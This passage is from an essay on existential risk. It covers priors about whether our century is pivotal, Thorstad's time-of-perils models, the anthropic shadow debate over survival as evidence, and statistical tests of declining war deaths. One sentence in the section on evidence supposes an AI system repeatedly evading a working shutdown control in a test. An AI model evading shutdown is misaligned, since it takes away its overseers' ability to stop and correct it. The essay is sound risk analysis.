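MacAskill replies in a footnote that this prior is very sensitive to the reference class and would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago. He also asks why "most influential" should get a different prior from "funniest". Part of the disagreement is about whether the prior applies to being the most influential person or to lock-in happening. Somebody has to be the most influential person, so the chances across everyone who ever lives must add up to 1, whereas lock-in may never happen, and if it does, it changes what later people can do.

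Suppose, as an illustration that comes from neither writer, that history lasts 10,000 centuries and exactly one of them is special. A uniform prior gives each century a 0.01% chance of being special. A simple alternative favours early centuries by making the probability for century *k* proportional to 1/*k*.

| Where the count starts | Number of the present century | Uniform prior | Prior proportional to 1/*k* |
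|---|---|---|---|
| The Industrial Revolution | 3rd | 0.01% | 3.4% |
| The first cities, about 6,000 years ago | 60th | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| Early humans, 200,000 years ago | 2,000th | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Counting from the Industrial Revolution instead of the first cities makes the prior probability that our century is special twenty times higher. If we count from early humans, the prior that favours early centuries gives our century a lower probability than the uniform prior does.

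The uniform prior has the opposite weakness, because it depends on when history ends. If humanity lasts ten million centuries instead of 10,000, the uniform figure falls a thousandfold, while the 3.4% figure falls only to 2.0%. Nobody knows the end date, and no start date is obviously correct.

### Is the danger temporary?

The claim that AI makes the present dangerous doesn't require our time to be the most important in history, but it may still matter whether the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that civilizations on many worlds invent technologies powerful enough to destroy themselves, and that some survive this "time of perils" while others perish. David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) states the time of perils hypothesis as a forecast that existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's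 future) will stay high for several centuries and then, if humanity survives, drop to a low level.

Thorstad examines how this hypothesis affects the value of reducing risk. He uses "pessimists" for people who put existential risk at around 20% this century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100. Pessimists often conclude that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable, but Thorstad argues that their pessimism makes that conclusion harder to defend.

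His simplest model gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% and 999 at a risk of 0.1%. Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*. Our chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, and surviving is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything after it, so the cut is worth *fv*. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut removes more of it, but the future we would save is proportionally shorter. A 10% cut is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%.

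Thorstad tries several changes to the model, but a high estimate of risk still lowers the value of reducing it. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk per century is 20%, but almost 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%. A 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk per century is 20%.

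Things change if the danger is temporary. Suppose that it lasts *N* centuries and the risk afterwards is much lower. A cut in this century's risk then also buys a better chance of reaching the safe period, and that adds *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) times the value of the safe period. *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad's later version of the paper, has the same model. It gives these values for a 10% cut when the risk during the perilous period is 20% a century:

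| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The pessimists' argument therefore works only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is extreme. Thorstad compares a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend to one who faces the same daily chance for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

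Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be short. Pessimists think new technology has made the present dangerous, but future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. He considers three reasons why risk might fall.

- Humanity may become wiser. Sagan and Ord both hope for this, but Thorstad finds few details about how it would happen. Even if all countries acted as one, he calculates, their reason to reduce existential risk would grow at most twentyfold, because several countries already contain a twentieth of the world's population.
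- Richer societies may buy more safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model makes risk rise with consumption and fall with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so under some conditions the best use of resources drives risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this probably the best argument for the hypothesis. He objects that pessimists blame technology more than consumption, and that countries may not spend what they should on a benefit they share with everyone else.
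- People may settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand this century. A deliberately released pathogen could travel to Mars with the settlers.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, for example by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks. According to MacAskill, almost two-thirds of Ord's one-in-six estimate comes from AI that does not share human values. Thorstad's doubts therefore do not cover the technology that worries many pessimists most.

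The critique *Extinction risk and longtermism* objects to the argument on different grounds. It quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If we are unsure, we should average over the possibilities, much as Mogensen averages over population sizes. Suppose there is only a one in a thousand chance that the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to one in ten million per century. In Thorstad's model, that chance alone makes a 10% cut in this century's risk worth about 160 centuries. People also disagree about whether we should act on small chances of enormous benefits, and none of these calculations estimates the current risk.

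The time of perils can also sound less likely than it is because it combines two claims. Suppose we initially thought there was a one in a thousand chance of risk jumping to 20% this century, and a one in ten chance that such a jump would be temporary. The prior probability of both is one in ten thousand. But a pessimist already accepts the jump, so they only need to add the one in ten chance that it is temporary. Someone who expects abrupt changes to be rare could reasonably put that chance lower, because it would take a second abrupt change to bring the risk down.

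### Counting inventions instead of centuries

Most of these priors spread probability evenly across centuries. If the danger comes from technology, it makes more sense to spread it evenly across inventions. Suppose that every major invention has the same small chance of being the disastrous one, and that this century produces 100 times as many inventions as the average over 10,000 centuries. Its share of the probability then rises from 0.01% to 1%. This prior includes MacAskill's point about fast growth from the start, instead of adding it later as evidence.

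The change also gives a reason to expect a time of perils, since the danger could fall once invention slows down. The risk should eventually fall if most of the harm comes while a technology is new and poorly understood. But nuclear weapons remain dangerous for as long as countries keep them, so an end to invention would stop that kind of risk from growing without removing it.

Counting inventions does not produce a neutral prior either, because someone has to decide whether the microwave oven counts as much as the transistor. But it directs attention to things we can investigate, such as how a technology works and how quickly its safeguards improve.

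### Evidence that could outweigh a low prior

Even a newspaper report of the winning lottery numbers can provide a likelihood ratio of ten million, because newspapers very rarely print the wrong numbers. The strength of evidence depends on its false-alarm rate, which is how often evidence of the same kind would appear if the claim were false. An abstract argument that AI will decide the whole future may have a high false-alarm rate. If a system repeatedly evaded a working shutdown control in a test, and other laboratories reproduced the result, that evidence would have a lower rate, but it would support a narrower claim.

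Several weaker pieces of evidence can also add up. Seven independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of ten million. Essays by people who have read one another's work aren't independent, so seven of them may provide little more evidence than one.

A claim about a particular technology usually needs less evidence than the claim that our time is special. MacAskill is right that anyone who rejects the hinge claim must also reject the view that AI will decide the entire future in our lifetimes. But they can still think that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next twenty years, because later centuries may face greater dangers. A risk of that size would still warrant precautions even if our time is not exceptional.

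In June 1945, a uniform prior over the 2,000 centuries of human history would have given the twentieth century a 0.05% chance of containing the first nuclear explosion. The physicists preparing the Trinity test in New Mexico did not need that figure, because they had measured how plutonium behaves. They were still unsure what would happen, and their bets on the size of the explosion ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT.

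## Survival as evidence about past risk

The physicists at Trinity could test plutonium in a laboratory, but for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other dangers to the whole species, we depend much more on the record of the past, which never contains an event that killed everyone. In the quiet-years calculation, eighty years without a wartime nuclear detonation counted as mild evidence of a low yearly risk because people would have noticed a detonation, but nobody would have been left to notice our extinction. If our survival is not evidence of how dangerous the past was, we have no baseline for judging whether the present is unusually dangerous.

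### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records make the worst catastrophes look rarer than they are, because such catastrophes would have left nobody to observe them. They call these unobservable past catastrophes the anthropic shadow.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption like the one at Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. It happens with probability *P* over some stretch of time, and humans survive it with probability *Q*. According to Bayes's rule, people who are alive afterwards, and know nothing else, should think that it happened with probability

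*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 1/11, or about 9%. The real chance, 50%, was 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

"Anthropic Shadow" argues that survival bias should affect our estimates of any poorly understood hazard that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, if we estimate its frequency mainly from traces on Earth. Its examples include impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares. Its plot of known impact craters by size and age shows no large recent ones. This could mean that large impacts are rare, but the paper notes that we would see the same gap if they were common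 and we had been lucky. Evidence from elsewhere reduces the problem. For example, astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies without this bias, because those explosions would not have killed anyone here.

Selection can also affect the evidence from disasters that left survivors. Ćirković's earlier *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) considers the asteroid impact of about 65 million years ago. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have caused the mass extinction that led to humans, so we should not be surprised to find one of that size in our past.

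In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle accelerator could trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a lower-energy state and the collapse would spread at the speed of light. They argued that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions with the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without triggering it. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record should not reassure us, because nobody survives vacuum decay, so any observer will find an undamaged Earth however often it happens.

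### Bounds from planets and fossils

Two research groups have looked for a baseline that withstands this objection. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) look at objects whose destruction would not have harmed life on Earth. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. This evidence puts an upper limit on the rate of most cosmic disasters, but not of vacuum decay, because nobody would see the damage before it reached them.

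One argument about the risk of vacuum decay uses the date when Earth formed. Let τ be the average waiting time for a catastrophe that permanently sterilises a given region of space. A region then survives for a time *t* with probability e^(−*t*/τ). If τ is short, almost all observers will live on planets that formed early, because few regions last long enough to produce observers later. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is evidence against a short τ.

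Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date and weighted each date by the chance of surviving until then. This let them calculate what fraction of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth. The unknown time that observers take to evolve cancels out of the calculation. If τ, the mean time to catastrophe, were below 2.5 billion years, that fraction would be under 5%, so 2.5 billion years is the lower limit on τ at 95% confidence. The limit is 1.6 billion years at 99% confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9%.

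This result also restores some of the reassurance that Hut and Rees offered. According to a safety report for the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, such disasters would occur naturally at least a thousand times as often as the collider would cause them. A natural rate below one per billion years therefore implies an accelerator risk below one in a trillion per year.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use how long our species has lasted to estimate how high the rate of extinction from natural causes could be. If that rate is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). They rule out rates that make our survival far less likely than it would be at a very low rate of 1 in 100 million a year.

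| Length of the record | Yearly risk that makes survival 10 times less likely | Yearly risk that makes it a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are likelihood ratios, so someone with an overwhelming prior belief in a higher rate could still keep it. But other evidence fits the bounds. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the highest fossil estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. One estimate puts large supervolcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, more frequent than 1 in 87,000, but such an eruption need not threaten the species. Archaeologists have found that communities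 in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider the anthropic objection that a species may need a long time to develop language, writing and science, in which case any scientist will find a long record of survival. They model this development in four ways. In one, it happens by chance at a constant rate, and the bounds on extinction risk loosen by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate is. This is because if species usually died out within a thousand years, the few that produced scientists would have done so unusually quickly, and their scientists would find a short record.

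The bias becomes severe only if the step takes a nearly fixed amount of time. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, a 200,000-year record of survival would be no evidence about past risk in this model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also calculate that, with an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be 1 in 200 million (their formula actually gives about 1 in 485 million). They argue that it would be overconfident to give science an even smaller chance of developing within the first ten thousand years.

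### Thomas's reply

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the observed frequency is a reliable guide to the true rate without correction. He accepts that survivors tend to have unusually quiet histories, which by itself suggests that the true rate is higher than the observed one. But long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel.

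Thomas's model, Supervolcano, has one person in each generation until life ends. An eruption occurs before each generation with probability *P*, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*. Jack is the *n*th Earthling, and *n* is large. He knows *Q* but not *P*, and he finds from the geological record that eruptions preceded a fraction *f* of the generations. Thomas says that Jack should become confident that *P* is close to *f*, just as he would become confident about a coin's bias after flipping it many times.

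Suppose Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch is almost no evidence about the smaller fish in the pond. Jack may seem to be in the same position if every eruption is fatal, because he could not have found an eruption in his past. But if Sarah knew that someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so what her evidence shows also depends on whether the size of the holes is informative.

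Survivorship bias works in the same way. David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned little about the diet, because he could probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. He would have learned a lot if he had randomly chosen ten young people who ate the diet and all had lived to 100.

To find out which version resembles Jack's situation, Thomas starts from an ordinary coin and changes one thing at a time.

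1. Jacob flips a coin many times and estimates its chance of landing heads from the frequency of heads.
2. Jacob's dog barks with probability 1 − *q* each time she sees heads, and this time she never barks. If there were *k* heads, the probability of silence is *q*^*k*, whatever the coin's bias. Once Jacob has counted the heads, her silence tells him nothing more about the coin.
3. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and studies the eruptions on Earth. An eruption corresponds to heads and a fatal eruption to a bark. The difference is that fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live.
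4. Jack studies the same eruptions from Earth. Unlike Jill, he would not exist if one of them had been fatal.

Thomas argues that none of these changes should affect the estimate. Jack and Jill can share all their information about the history of Earth and Mars, and each can know that they are either Jack or Jill. The main thing left for Jack to learn is that he is Jack. Whatever the value of *P*, he should have thought he was equally likely to be Jack or Jill, so learning that he is Jack gives him no evidence about *P*.

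The figure of 5.5 is the right answer to a different question, in which Jack already knows *P* and *Q*. If he knew that *P* was 0.5 and *Q* was 0.1, he should expect to find eruptions before only about 1/11 of the past generations. But finding eruptions before 1/11 of them doesn't mean he should conclude that *P* is 0.5. Thomas compares this mistake to base-rate neglect, as when someone interprets a medical test without considering how common the disease is. Because Jack has a long line of ancestors, he should already have been convinced that eruptions are very rare. Finding some in the record raises his estimate, but only to the observed frequency.

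A more general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* supports Thomas on this point. For *N* possible disasters of which *k* occurred, Ćirković and colleagues start from a uniform prior and update on both the record and survival. The resulting probability of a disaster rate α is proportional to α^*k*(1 − α)^(*N* − *k*), apart from a factor for how deadly the disasters are. It peaks at the observed frequency, *k*/*N*. In their example of two disasters out of four, the most probable rate is 50%, with no correction for the anthropic shadow.

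### Ten eruptions in a hundred generations

We, not Thomas, invented the following example to show the cancellation in numbers. Suppose eruptions preceded 10 of the last 100 generations and life had a 0.5 chance of surviving each eruption. What was the true eruption rate?

If we look only at planets that survived, the eruption rate seems to be about 18% per generation. At that rate, the typical survivor would have had eruptions in 10% of its generations, because planets with more eruptions usually died. The general formula for this estimate is *f* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*), where *f* is the share of a survivor's generations that had eruptions and *q* is the chance of surviving an eruption. Here, the formula gives 0.1/0.55.

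However, few planets would survive a rate of 18%.

| True rate | Chance of surviving 100 generations | Chance of exactly 10 eruptions, given survival | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0% | 0.02% | 1 in 61,000 |
| 10% | 0.59% | 2.2% | 1 in 7,800 |
| 18.2% | 0.007% | 13% | 1 in 104,000 |

Among survivors, a record of exactly 10 eruptions is about six times as likely at the 18.2% rate as at 10%. But survival is about 82 times as likely at 10%, so the combined evidence favours 10% by about 13.5 to one.

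We can find the peak directly. For a rate *p*, with *k* eruptions in *n* generations, the logarithm of the full likelihood is

*k* ln *p* + (*n* − *k*) ln(1 − *p*) + a constant

The constant includes the probability of surviving all ten eruptions, 0.5¹⁰ or about 1 in 1,000, which is the same for every value of *p*. The slope of the curve is *k*/*p* − (*n* − *k*)/(1 − *p*). It is zero at *p* = *k*/*n*, or 10%, which is also the answer an astronomer on another planet would get.

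Thomas makes the same correction to the other two studies. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans would become observers and asked what our survival adds. But humans had to survive long enough to become observers, so the fact that we did is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes all the evidence, the likelihood is the original e^(−μ*t*) multiplied by the chance that humans who survive this long have become observers by now. That chance does not depend on μ, so the original bounds hold even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop.

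Tegmark and Bostrom discarded evidence they could have used. Vacuum decay has not reached us in the roughly 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Counting that survival directly gives a likelihood of e^(−13.7/τ), where τ is the mean time to decay in billions of years. This likelihood falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5, so the simple method they rejected as biased gives a stronger lower bound than their 2.5 billion years. If Thomas is right, Hut and Rees were also justified in using the Earth's survival as evidence.

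### What Thomas has to assume

Thomas's argument relies on a rule about chance and a rule about identity. Under the first, if all you know about a coin flip is that it has chance *p* of landing heads, your confidence in heads should be *p*. It matters whether this rule applies before or after you know who you are, even though the rule itself sounds uncontroversial.

If Jacob has forgotten who he is and thinks the world contains either 10 people or 100, learning that he is Jacob favours the smaller world by ten to one, because he had a one in ten chance of being Jacob there and a one in a hundred chance in the larger world. If heads would lead to a larger population, learning his identity will lower his confidence in heads. His confidence can match the known chance of heads before he learns who he is or afterwards, but not both. Thomas thinks it should match afterwards, because ordinary reasoning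 about coins should not depend on how many people a flip will eventually affect, or on what someone should believe in the bizarre situation of not knowing who they are.

The rule about identity is the one that links Jack to Jill. Under this rule, when the evidence leaves open only who you are, you should treat all the possibilities as equally likely.

Other writers start from more general rules. One is the self-sampling assumption from MacAskill's argument, applied to some reference class of observers. Another, the self-indication assumption, adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Both have strange consequences. Under the self-sampling assumption, being among the first billion humans favours a total of one billion over a total of one trillion by a thousand to one. This reasoning is known as the doomsday argument. The self-indication assumption avoids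 this conclusion but has a "presumptuous philosopher" problem, which *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes as a strong preference for theories of a highly populated universe.

Neither assumption produces an anthropic shadow in a simple case. Jessica Taylor, in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023), imagines a world in which a cold war would cause extinction with a probability of either 99% or 10%. The chance of survival is then either 1% or 90%, so for someone living after the war, both assumptions favour the lower risk by 90 to one. The results match because every history that is still possible has the same total population.

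If a lower risk also means a longer future, the self-sampling assumption produces a doomsday effect, which favours higher rates. The effect is small for the hundred generations of eruptions. If that planet is the only one and the reference class includes everyone who ever lives on it, the odds favouring a rate of 10% over 18.2% fall from about 13.5:1 to about 12.6:1. The effect comes from the people who may live later, not from the hidden catastrophes.

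### A defence that remains

To restore the argument for an anthropic shadow, we would need a reason to ignore the evidence from our survival. Toby Crisford considers two in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. One is that we could never have observed our own non-existence, so we should never treat our existence as surprising.

Crisford tests whether survival carries information by imagining two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, play Russian roulette and survive. If survival carries no information, you should be indifferent about switching guns for a second round. But someone who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while someone who plans to switch has about a one in 1,000 chance. Jonas Moss had defended treating existence as given, but in the comments he came to agree that this looked incoherent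 for such decisions. He remained uneasy about pretending that we could have observed non-existence.

The other reason is better. Suppose there are enough inhabited planets that some will reach the hundredth generation at any plausible eruption rate. Suppose also that we should think of ourselves as randomly chosen from the observers in their planets' hundredth generation. Someone in our position would then have existed whatever the rate, so our survival would not be evidence about it, and the survivors-only estimate of 18% would be correct.

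The first supposition may well be true, since the universe may be large enough. Crisford objects to the second because it is unclear whether observers at the same point in history are those living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after language began. A wider reference class that includes earlier generations makes survival informative again, but it also produces a doomsday effect. Crisford adds that Bostrom himself, in *Anthropic Bias*, trusts anthropic conclusions only when they are fairly insensitive to the choice of reference class.

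Brewer and colleagues give another reason to doubt the narrow class. Their method combines the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists with the probability of being that person out of everyone in the class. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and doesn't know how many people live in any country. If the class consists of people from Wales and the United States, her being born in Wales supports hypotheses in which a larger share of the class is Welsh. They argue that extending the class to the whole United Kingdom and North America would not change her substantive conclusions, but they leave a formal theory of this for later work.

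They add that the class has to be large enough for the question. If it contained only Welsh people, Alice could learn nothing about the size of Wales from her birthplace. Likewise, if it contains only people on planets that lasted as long as ours, we can't learn from our survival how often planets last that long. The choice of class makes survival uninformative, so this defence, though consistent, needs a reason for the choice that does not already assume the shadow.

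### Hazards younger than the record

If survival counts as evidence, it gives us a baseline for natural extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bounds on that risk range from 1 in 870,000 to 1 in 14,000 a year, or about 0.01% to 0.7% over a century. A 1% chance that some technology will cause human extinction this century would be higher than all of these bounds, though not much higher than the largest.

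We can't use the long record to judge whether a technology poses such a risk, because the bounds cover only hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history. In e^(−μ*t*), *t* must be the length of time the hazard has existed. For nuclear weapons that is about eighty years, and the preceding 199,920 years contain no information about them. For a newer hazard, Thomas's argument lets us count the years since it appeared, but as the quiet-years calculation showed, a few safe years are weak evidence.

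We can use the bounds to calculate how much technology would need to have worsened an old hazard for it to pose a given risk today. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for a naturally occurring disease to now have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing our extinction each year, modern conditions such as air travel would need to have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, and by at least 870 under their most optimistic bound. They think human-made risks probably do exceed natural ones, but say this judgement relies far more on speculation. They base it partly on John F. Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war in 1962.

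A long record of survival can bound the risk of a new technology if nature has already been doing the same thing. This works for particle accelerators because cosmic rays cause similar collisions far more often. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bounds do not generally apply to disasters that new technology makes possible, such as nuclear war or the release of an engineered microorganism. Natural epidemics are at least a partial precedent for engineered microorganisms, but AI has no known natural counterpart that has been running for millions of years.

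## Statistical tests on the record of wars and catastrophes

War is a human-made danger with a much longer record than AI. It also leaves survivors who can count the dead, so the dispute about unobservable catastrophes hardly affects it. War is therefore a good test of how much we can learn from a single history using statistics.

### Simulating histories in which nothing changed

An apparent trend may be real or it may be luck. To judge which, a statistician can fit a model whose rules stay the same over time, use it to generate thousands of artificial histories, and count how many look at least as unusual as the real one. Luck is a poor explanation if only one in a thousand does, but an adequate one if half do.

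How surprising a pattern is depends on which other outcomes would count as equally unusual. The chance that seven particular coin flips all land heads is 1 in 128, but about 32% of sequences of 100 flips contain a run of at least seven heads. Anyone who notices such a run after the fact should use the larger figure, because they would have noticed the run wherever it fell.

### The long peace

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades since 1945 the "long peace" because the great powers had avoided another world war. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether that calm is exceptional. He explained the analysis again in a book chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). His data, from the Correlates of War project, cover 95 wars between recognised states that began between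 1823 and 2003. Each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

Clauset's no-change model has two parts, which the British scientist and pacifist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s. One part describes how deadly wars are. Above a threshold of 7,061 battle deaths, which 51 of the 95 wars reached, the sizes fit a power law:

share of these wars with more than *x* deaths = (*x* / 7,061)^(−0.53)

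Under this formula, a war that reaches the threshold has a 30% chance of killing at least ten times as many people and about a 1 in 60 chance of being as deadly as the Second World War.

The other part describes when wars begin. It assumes each year has the same chance of a new war, with one starting every 1.91 years on average. Clauset found both parts statistically plausible, although the timing fits less closely than the sizes (the p-values are 0.13 for timing and 0.78 for sizes, and a value near zero would count against the model). *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) found that the gaps between conflicts also follow a power law. Long gaps would then be more common than under a constant rate, so a long peace would be even weaker evidence of change.

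In his main simulations, Clauset kept the real starting years and gave each war a size drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the sizes of the 95 real wars. He counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003.

Neither the 64-year period with few large wars nor the 27-year era of the world wars stood out from the simulated histories. About 62% of the simulations contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% contained ten or more large wars within 27 years.

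The 62% is the chance of such a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer starting in the last 64 years in particular would be about 10%. Neither figure is low enough to rule out luck, and the right one depends on why we picked 1945. Gaddis noticed the calm after forty years of it, which favours the 62%. But someone could have predicted a change just from the arrival of nuclear weapons and the United Nations in 1945, which favours the 10%.

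The choice of comparison period matters at least as much. Clauset's counts imply nine large wars between 1823 and 1913, or one every ten years, compared with one every 12.8 years during the long peace. The long peace stands out mainly because the years just before it were so violent. An earlier article, *The Long Peace* (2003), also found that major powers were less involved in war between 1816 and 1913 than during the long peace. Periods of peace as long as the 42 years it examined occurred slightly more than 30% of the time.

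### Another hundred years

Clauset also calculated how long the calm would have to last before it became statistically unusual. He extended the simulations past 2003 and assumed that real large wars would continue at a rate of one every 12.8 years. The real total would fall below 95% of the simulated totals only after another 100 to 140 years. Even a complete absence of large wars after 2003 would bring that date forward by only a few decades. He told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who fought and why, might reduce the time needed.

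The wait is so long partly because war sizes have a heavy tail. Clauset illustrates this by supposing that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. If we met these people in random order, we would see so many tiny people in a row that we might conclude giants had died out. A long run of smaller wars can mislead us in the same way. With an exponent like the one Clauset found, the theoretical average war size is infinite, so the average of the wars so far never settles on a stable value, and one new war can be larger than all the earlier ones combined.

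The other reason is that large wars are rare. Before 1939, one occurred every 6.2 years on average. If the underlying rate then halved, we would expect five in the next 64 years instead of ten. Random variation is large enough that a test at the usual significance level would detect this change only about 40% of the time, even if we knew the earlier rate exactly.

If the rules are constant, the model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a century. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who also found no long-term decline in war, measures a war's size relative to population. According to the Mershon Center, he estimates about a 13% chance of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population over the next hundred years, if people keep fighting 50 wars a century. Both estimates assume that the past rules will continue, so neither is evidence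 for that assumption.

The model's median waiting time for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years. Clauset told Nautilus that the absence of such a war from earlier history suggests that the rules governing wars changed at some point before the last 200 years. This is a weak test, because the world did not have a billion people until about 1800, but it shows that a model can fit two centuries well and still fail outside them.

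### The case for a real decline

The psychologist Steven Pinker popularized the view that violence has declined in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), and the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb replied that the long peace was a statistical illusion. In his answer, *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker cites more than the number of wars: territorial conquest had almost vanished, countries had cut conscription and military spending relative to their economies, and developed states no longer planned wars against one another. He adds that scholars had noticed many of these changes more than three decades earlier, so they were not selected in hindsight after a lucky run of peace.

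Simulations like Clauset's do not use evidence about changes in how states treat each other. If France and Germany stop preparing to fight each other, we have a reason to expect fewer wars long before the count of wars can confirm it. Such changes can also reverse quickly. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, conquest has returned to Europe and governments there have raised military spending. Pinker wrote that war could be less likely than before while the worst possible war had become more destructive.

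Other researchers have looked for a decline in the same war data. In a post for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort searched Clauset's 95 wars for a change point, the date that best divides a record into two periods with different distributions. He found the clearest break in February 1965, during the Vietnam War. Clauset estimated the exponent at 1.53 for the whole record (the formula above uses this number minus one), while Hjort estimated it at 1.45 before the break and 1.93 after it. These estimates imply that the share of wars over the threshold that would kill more than a million people in battle fell from about one in nine to about one in a hundred.

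Hjort reports a p-value of 0.007 for this difference. But he tested the date at which the two periods differed most, and a search for the biggest difference will find a fairly big one even in random data. His broader test for a change at any date was not significant, and a version tuned to detect this kind of break gave a p-value of 0.06.

*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) developed the method further by modelling the sizes of all 95 wars instead of only the deadliest. It found that 1950 was the most likely date of a change for the better. Hjort told the magazine Apollon that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but he still saw a clear difference between the periods before and after.

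Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for any number of breaks in the record of battle deaths and found them around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. They first tested the available methods on simulated data with 600 events and a single break in the middle, and most methods found the wrong number of breaks. They chose one that did comparatively well, but the simulation results are a reason for caution about any single date.

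### Wars that the data left out

The strongest evidence for a decline comes from Project Mars, a new database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, which Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel use in *After the Hemoclysm*. They argue that Clauset's source makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful because it includes early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. Clauset's source therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it omits the Opium Wars and the American Civil War.

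Up to 1950, there were an average of 1.34 wars a year. At that rate, there would have been about 82 wars between 1951 and 2011, but there were 49. The probability of so few by chance is below 1 in 10,000. For the deadlier half of the wars, the same calculation gives about 40, but there were 28, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. For the deadliest quarter, Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a slowdown.

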